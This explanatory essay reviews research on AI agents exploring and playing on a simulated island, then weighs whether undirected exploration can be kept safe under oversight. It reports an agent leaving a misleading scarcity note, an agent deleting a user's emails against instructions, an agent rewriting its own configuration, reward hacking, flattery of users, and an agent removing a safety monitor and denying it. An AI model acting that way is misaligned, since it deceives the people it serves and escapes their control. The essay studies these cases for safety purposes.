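| Minimal guidance, notes unreadable | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Agents encouraged to be creative wrote the most but neglected to eat and reproduce, so their populations soon died out. With minimal guidance, agents built on one another's notes, and one early exchange of greetings grew into a detailed plan for sharing energy. However, most notes added nothing new, according to the AI model that scored them.

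The agents were usually cooperative, which the researchers link to training that makes language models helpful. In one exception, an agent left a note warning that food was scarce in the south and recorded privately that it hoped to keep the others away.

### Free choice or habits from training

Szeider and Ou both attribute the recurring themes to training. When a prompt leaves the choice open, a model tends to produce whatever its training has made most probable. This easily explains the to-do app, a standard beginner's exercise. The Game of Life is a less common choice, and Ou speculates that Claude's training gave it a preference for systems that organise themselves.

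Training is a likely cause of this behavior because different models behaved differently in the same setting, while runs of the same model were often alike. Kozachek and Srivastava also found larger differences between models than between prompts. Models that produced something more often in the workplaces also tended to do so in a nearly empty set of files, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.79. Similarly, models keep choosing oak when asked to name a tree. But the setting matters too, since an agent with a computer writes programs and one with only a notebook reflects.

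An agent can learn something new from an activity it chose because of its training, just as a child can discover something while playing a game learned from a friend. The agent learns when it encounters something it didn't already know and changes what it does as a result. A model that has seen thousands of to-do apps is unlikely to learn much by building another. Cloos and colleagues put their agents in an unfamiliar world with its own rules, where there is more to learn.

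### Thirty hours on an island

The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest of which is called the Spire. An agent receives a text description of where everything is, and can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. The designers also included a hidden feature that makes new cubes appear if the rock lands hard enough.

Thirteen agents spent thirty hours on the island, each on its own copy. They ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 through Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. The first message to each agent was just "Begin", and whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic request to continue doing whatever it wanted.

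Every hour, the system cleared the agent's conversation and restored the island to its original state. The agent kept only a folder containing a log of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs it had written. The model's weights never changed, so anything the agent learned had to be in that folder.

The agents began from the same start but did quite different things. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in its second hour and the latest in its thirtieth. Agent 9 bowled the rock at cubes arranged as pins. It also threw the ring into the sea, then built a stone heart in the ring's memory. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform. In nearly every hour, it arranged cubes into a new picture, such as a butterfly, an anchor or a sailboat.

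### Four signs of play

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play, which overlap with the criteria biologists use for animals:

- **The agent makes its own rules.** One hopped around a ring of eight cubes without letting itself touch the ground.
- **It returns to activities and varies them.** A simple game of throw and catch developed into juggling with several objects.
- **It makes believe.** An agent arranged twelve cubes as a clock face and stood where the hour hand should point.
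- **It pursues goals for their own sake and holds them lightly.** One cancelled its own record of 50 juggling cycles after noticing that they had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than a single throw needs to rise and fall. It then completed ten proper cycles in 30.7 seconds.

To score these signs, they gave another model, Claude Opus 5, the records of three agents at a time, one from each of three Claude models, with the models' names removed. The judge identified episodes of play and rated each sign from 0 to 100 by comparing the episode with examples of human play. For self-made rules, a person who moved a ball towards a target in the ordinary way would score 0, and a person who decided the ball must bounce exactly three times first would score 50. Only actions on the island counted, so an agent couldn't score by describing itself as playful.

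Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on every sign as Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models. The scores were totals over ten hours, so an agent could score higher by playing more often or more elaborately.

### Later performance on set goals

To test whether the agents had learned anything useful, Cloos and colleagues gave each of them an hour on a fresh island to pursue each of four goals. They compared the results with those of thirteen otherwise identical agents with blank memory files.

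| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; most was 6 |
| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

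The twelve original cubes can make only two five-block towers, so an agent that built more must have discovered how to make new cubes with the rock. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 8 against 2 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence for a benefit, though not overwhelming, because each group had only thirteen agents.

Experience gave no advantage in building a single tall tower. Two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, shorter than any newcomer's. The newcomers may have learned all they needed within the hour.

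### Editing the agents' memories

Cloos and colleagues then edited the memory files of three agents to test whether particular notes caused the differences. They repeated each goal five times with the original files and five with the edited ones.

Agent 2 had written down how to make cubes by throwing the rock. When every mention of this technique was deleted, the number of five-block towers the agent built fell from six to two, while its results on the other three goals didn't change significantly. This is strong evidence that its advantage depended on that specific knowledge, because a general disruption to its memory should have lowered the other scores too.

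Some of the agents' notes were false. Agent 7 wrote that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. Deleting this note made the agent's towers significantly taller.

A false belief can be hard to correct because it may discourage the actions that would disprove it. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that a jump lifted it only about two centimetres, and advised itself not to waste time trying to climb. Other agents climbed by jumping as they moved, but agent 12 stayed on the ground for all thirty hours, and again in the tests. The file's instructions were to update any belief that proved wrong, but this can't help if the agent never tests the belief.

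Such mistakes differed from agent to agent, so Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents share what they learn. The other twelve agents had all learned that jumping worked and could have corrected agent 12. Sharing could also spread mistakes unless agents check one another's claims before adopting them.

### A throw the designers didn't know about

Six of the thirteen agents discovered that a block goes much higher if they throw it while jumping. The designers hadn't known that this was possible. Codex had written part of the island's program for them, and had added a rule that they hadn't asked for:

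speed of the object = speed of the throw + 6 upwards + 0.35 × speed of the agent's body

Because each speed here has a direction, an agent rising at 10 metres per second adds 3.5 metres per second to the block's upward speed, and one falling at 10 metres per second subtracts 3.5.

Agent 1 noticed the effect when a block it expected to reach a height of about 26 reached 32. It suspected that the block was picking up some of the agent's upward speed. If so, a throw made while falling should go lower than one made standing still, even if the agent was higher up when it let go. It tried this, and the block reached only 16.3, compared with 19.6 from a standing throw.

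This was a well-designed test, because a higher release point alone would have made the block go higher. The technique also helped agent 1 throw a block onto the Spire, which took one minute with the technique and 19 minutes after Cloos and colleagues deleted it from the agent's memory. But in the other test, the agent put more objects on the Spire after the deletion, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

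The idea was probably not new to the model. Thrown objects also pick up the thrower's speed in the real world, and the model's training data surely covered this. But the agent still had to find out that the same thing happened on this island, where a line of code it couldn't see determined whether the effect existed and how strong it was.

### Prompts and encouragement

In the main runs, a file described the agents as curious. Cloos and colleagues also did five runs without that file and with a much shorter prompt, and found no clear difference in the range of activities. Five runs could miss a moderate effect, but the agents evidently didn't need to be told to be curious.

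The agents' activity wasn't entirely spontaneous. They still received automatic messages asking them to continue, and in earlier trials without the hourly reset, agents often became idle after a few hours. The blank knowledge file also came with advice to separate facts from hypotheses and to note what evidence would settle a question, which may explain some of their scientific habits. None of this explains the difference in test scores, because the newcomers started with the same files.

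What the agents did also depended on the model. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the same prompts and thirty hours but did far fewer kinds of things. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files, and only one reported building a tower. The tests on the four goals covered only Opus 4.7, so there is no evidence yet that other models would benefit from thirty free hours.

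### Whether it was really play

A language model judged which episodes counted as play, and it came from the same company as the agents it scored highest. It didn't see the models' names, but it might still have favoured a familiar style of writing. Kozachek and Srivastava found that a model's ratings of agents' behaviour agreed well with people's on seven of nine questions. Agreement was poor on how substantial an agent's work was, but people also disagreed with each other on that question.

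The play scores are therefore only a rough guide. The towers and the objects on the Spire are much firmer evidence because anyone can count them.

Another objection is that a model trained on human writing may only be imitating play. Basketball, constellations and memorials all come from human culture, and an assistant trained to check its work might check a juggling record out of habit. Cloos and colleagues reply that the agents can't simply have been replaying training examples, because the island was new to them and they learned things there that helped them later.

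That reply works well for learning but less well for play. Agent 2 could not have learned from a book how this particular rock behaved, and the memory edits show that it used what it had learned. Its choice of games may still have been imitation. This matters less than it seems for measuring a benefit, because an agent that copies the idea of bowling can still find out what happens when the rock lands.

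### The missing comparison with practice

The most serious weakness is that no comparison agents spent the same thirty hours practising the four goals or other goals on the island. The results therefore show that the agents learned from experience, but not that they benefited from choosing what to do.

Practice might well have worked better, as training on tasks did in Ye and colleagues' experiments. An agent told to build towers for thirty hours wouldn't have spent time drawing sailboats and would have had many chances to discover the rock's effect.

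One of the newcomers shows how practice could help and how it could fail. It calculated that twelve cubes were enough for only two towers, built them and declared the goal complete. With time left, it started trying other things and noticed a new cube after moving the rock. It threw the rock to see whether more cubes would appear, and went on to build five towers. The agent therefore found the technique during a single hour with a goal, but only after it thought it had finished.

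A fair test would compare three groups of agents over thirty hours. One group would explore freely, one would practise the four goals, and one would divide its time between the two. All three would then attempt those goals and some new ones. Free exploration is most likely to help with the new goals, since an agent can't practise for a task it doesn't know about. Even there, agents that had practised other tasks on the island might do just as well, because they too would have learned how the rock, the platforms and the jumps worked.

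## Whether undirected exploration can be kept safe

Letting an AI agent explore is fairly safe if its mistakes are harmless or reversible, people can see what it did, and it has permission to experiment. The island where agents spent thirty hours without a task met these conditions, but ordinary buildings and the open internet usually don't. Restricting agents to set objectives would not remove the danger, because an agent pursuing a badly chosen objective can also do unforeseen harm.

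### Why exploration and oversight may conflict

The argument that they conflict has three steps:

1. Exploration is useful because nobody can foresee its results.
2. People oversee a machine by foreseeing what it will do or checking what it has done.
3. Therefore, the more a machine explores, the less people can oversee it.

The first step is only partly true. Exploration is useful only if the machine learns something new, but what it learns doesn't have to be new to the people in charge. The island's designers had deliberately hidden the rock's cube-making effect, and finding it was still useful to the agents. Similarly, a robot that tries every door in a building learns which one is locked, even if the caretaker already knew.

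Advocates of open-endedness want more than this. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system by how novel and how learnable its products are to an observer. Let L(s, t) be the average error of an observer who watches the system until time s and then predicts what it will produce at time t. The two conditions are:

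- **Novelty:** for any s < t, there is a later time u at which L(s, u) > L(s, t).
- **Learnability:** for any s < t < u, L(t, u) < L(s, u).

Someone who watched for one hour might predict hour 5 with an error of 2 and hour 10 with an error of 4. Someone who watched for nine hours might predict hour 10 with an error of only 1.

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) conclude from the novelty condition that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, so a safety test can go out of date. A robot arm might pass a test when it can only push boxes, then become dangerous when it learns to throw them. But the learnability condition helps an overseer who keeps watching, so the definition only rules out relying on a single inspection.

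Overseers also don't need to predict everything a system will do. They can instead limit the harm it can do, which is often easier. For example, nobody could predict what the next Picbreeder image would look like, but it was certain to be a small picture on a website.

Checking what a machine has done is enough only if someone can still stop or repair the damage. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent that had been told to ask before acting. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for AI agents, which dropped this instruction when it shortened the agent's record of the conversation. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In another reported case, an agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

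The email agent was pursuing a task, so its failure is evidence about long-running agents in general rather than about undirected exploration. It still shows that an overseer needs a reliable way to stop an agent, whatever the agent is doing.

The third step assumes that oversight stays the same while exploration increases. Sheth and colleagues similarly argue that improving any two of safety, speed and novelty must worsen the third. This is plausible for a fixed amount of oversight, but they don't prove it, and better checking could reduce the trade-off. Lean, for example, can quickly confirm a proof that no mathematician expected. Most discoveries can't be checked this way, and a correct result can still be dangerous.

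### Mistakes that can't be undone

Safe exploration is the problem of finding good behaviour without trying anything disastrous. Trial and error is badly suited to this because a machine usually learns that an action is disastrous by taking it.

Suppose the warehouse arm's gripper snaps if it swings at 1.8 metres per second or more, and nobody knows this limit. An arm that picks speeds at random between 0 and 3 metres per second has a 40% chance of breaking its gripper on the first swing and a 92% chance of breaking it within five swings.

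A more careful arm starts at 1 metre per second, which its operators know is safe, and goes up by 0.1 at a time. It stops when a sensor shows that the strain on the gripper has passed 80% of the breaking point. If strain grows with the square of speed, these are some of the readings:

| Speed (metres per second) | Strain, as a share of the breaking point |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 31% |
| 1.4 | 60% |
| 1.6 | 79% |
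| 1.7 | 89%, so the arm stops |

The robot arm has found nearly all of its safe range without breaking anything. Sheth and colleagues discuss methods of this kind, which keep exploration close to behaviour that people already know is safe. The method works here because the danger grows gradually and the sensor detects it. It might not protect a gripper with a hidden crack, which could snap without warning.

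Caution can also prevent the kind of discovery people hope to get from undirected exploration. A robot arm that makes only small changes to what it already does may never discover a very different technique, such as sliding a parcel instead of lifting it.

Rewarding novelty could make accidents more likely, since a broken gripper moves in ways that an intact one can't. A similar effect probably led a curiosity-driven agent to keep jumping over a dangerous skull in Montezuma's Revenge. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) suggests a simple benchmark for this problem, in which an algorithm must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing a robot that crashes into a wall.

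### Building a playground

Exploring in a simulator makes most of this caution unnecessary, because operators can restore whatever the agent breaks. When an island agent threw its only ring into the sea, the ring stayed lost until the hourly reset restored it. The agents had no access to the internet, the simulator's code or one another's runs. Cloos and colleagues recorded the state of the world and each agent's written reasoning, actions and memory files, so they could replay what had happened.

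Even so, the agents' mid-jump throws showed that the designers didn't fully understand their own island. That surprise was harmless, but a barrier meant to contain an agent could also have a gap its designers don't know about, so it needs testing like any other safety equipment.

A robot that was safe in simulation may be unsafe in the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from moving agents out of simulation. They suggest training agents in a rough simulation and then testing them in a more accurate one. This is cheaper than using real robots, but both simulations could leave out the same hazard.

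Simulators also can't include facts that nobody knows, such as an undiscovered fault in a particular warehouse's floor, so some of the most useful exploration has to happen in the real place. It might be confined to a fenced area with cheap objects, low speed limits and an operator who can cut the power.

### Knowing when play is allowed

Cloos and colleagues want to develop play in machines, but they warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and weaken the oversight that keeps agents under control. They argue that an agent, like a child, should explore freely in a suitable setting and follow instructions strictly elsewhere, such as when it drives a car on the road or operates a robot in a factory. They call for extra monitoring while agents play, and for developing play alongside existing safety methods.

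The experiment gives little evidence of how serious this problem is. After thirty hours of free exploration, the agents pursued the goals they were given, but the tests measured how well they performed, not whether they would stop a favourite activity when told to. The models' weights also never changed, and training a model to be more playful could affect its obedience more than letting it write notes about an island.

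An agent also needs a clear signal that it is free to play. Without one, it has to guess, as in the version of the free-play proposal that doesn't announce when scoring begins.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, requires a model to assume that any side effects are real until someone clearly tells it that they are not, even if its task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes this rule from the October 2026 version and objects that it should cover all effects, not just side effects. With that change, it would be a good rule for playgrounds, because permission to take risks would have to come from a person.

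### How much to restrain open-ended systems

Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, and they expect open-ended AI to become increasingly important to safety research. If they are right, developers can't avoid these risks by giving up open-endedness and still build superhuman AI. But in 2026, AI systems working on assigned goals solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which complicates the first claim. Open-endedness may be essential only if superhuman intelligence includes choosing new problems as well as solving given ones.

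Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended AI could be very useful, but want developers to address its risks before deploying it widely. Despite their paper's title, they don't call for broad limits on creativity. They would allow more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics. Their suggestions include:

- limiting how much each new product can differ from the last, so that people can keep up;
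- having cheap monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones;
- developing overseers that evolve alongside the system they watch.

An evolving overseer could become unpredictable too, and people would then have to oversee it as well.

Some researchers think open-ended methods can make AI safer by generating varied, difficult tests that expose a model's weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but reply that the same methods can produce failures in conditions nobody has tested. These points can both be true, because a search for a model's weaknesses can be confined to a sealed test environment, but an open-ended agent working in the world can't.

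### The dangers of a fixed objective

A fixed objective seems easier to oversee. Sheth and colleagues point out that when a machine maximises a known reward, people can at least expect behaviour that earns a high reward. But they may not foresee what that behaviour will be.

Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. If a room contains 100 grams of dirt and each gram earns a point, cleaning it properly earns 100 points. Collecting the same 100 grams ten times earns 1,000 points, even though the floor is still dirty.

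This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable when people or machines are rewarded for raising it. The weight of dirt collected is a reasonable measure of cleaning until a machine finds a way to raise the weight without cleaning. A more powerful search is more likely to find one. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users was probably a real case, with users' approval as the measure.

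Undirected exploration often replaces the objective with another measure that an agent can exploit. An agent rewarded for prediction error can collect that reward by watching the noisy television, and one rewarded for novelty can do so by wandering the empty space outside the open maze. Some newer systems ask an AI model to judge what is interesting, but Sheth and colleagues warn that the model's standards may not match human values. Random movement has no score to exploit, but it discovers little in a large environment and can still break a gripper.

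A simulated agent that seeks surprise by watching static wastes only computing time, but a capable agent in the real world could find that breaking things is an easy way to be surprised. Changing how surprise is measured can reduce this harm.

Exploration may be safer when an agent is willing to drop its goals. One island agent cancelled its own juggling record because the count no longer measured juggling. An agent trained only to raise the count would have had no reason to do that. However, one episode can't show how reliable such judgement is, and an agent that drops its own bad goals might also drop goals that people care about.

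### Drives that designers didn't choose

Open-ended search is also difficult to keep safe because designers control its products only indirectly. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy. The designer may hope for a useful and harmless intelligence but reward only survival and reproduction, expecting intelligence to follow. The resulting agents may develop drives that match neither what the designer wanted nor what the designer rewarded. Human hunger, for example, evolved because it helped people survive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

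Ecoffet and colleagues add that such a mismatch can be good. People use birth control, and they pursue art, justice and friendship far beyond what reproduction requires. On this view, much of what is valuable in human life exists because people went beyond what evolution rewarded, and designers might sometimes want agents to go beyond what their training rewarded.

It is risky to rely on undirected exploration to give machines values that people would approve of. People approve of how evolution led humans to value more than reproduction because they judge the result by human values. A designer who had wanted only descendants would count birth control as a failure, and people could be just as disappointed by what machines came to value. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the outcome may depend partly on whether there are objective moral truths that a reasoning agent would discover, which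 philosophers dispute.

Breeding and ecology give mixed evidence about whether people can control open-ended processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape what evolution has produced. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore make few firm recommendations. They propose studying control in small, low-stakes systems, for instance by copying a search partway through and seeing how far the copies diverge.

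### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

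This judgement does not permit models to choose their own purposes. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. A model can warn a user about a bad decision, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually want as the user's choice. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a new section on human oversight also requires models to remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

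These rules seem compatible with exploration that somebody has asked for. If a user puts an agent on a simulated island and tells it to do as it likes, the agent can follow the user's intention by playing. It would be harder to justify an agent experimenting with the user's files after finishing a job early.

The new Spec also gives less prominence to curiosity. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI cut back an earlier version's section telling the model to be curious as part of retiring its style guidance. He thinks this was a mistake because curiosity is more than a matter of style. A model can still explore on request without being told to have a curious personality, so the change doesn't show that OpenAI opposes exploration.

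Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's published constitution for Claude as emphasising character and virtue, while the Spec relies on principles and rules of action. He thinks the October update may have widened this difference. Good character might help an agent in situations that no rule covers, which exploration is likely to produce often. Explicit rules, however, let an overseer compare a recorded action with a written limit.

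Neither kind of document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An agent that is free to explore therefore needs good instructions and outside limits, including a monitor it can't remove.
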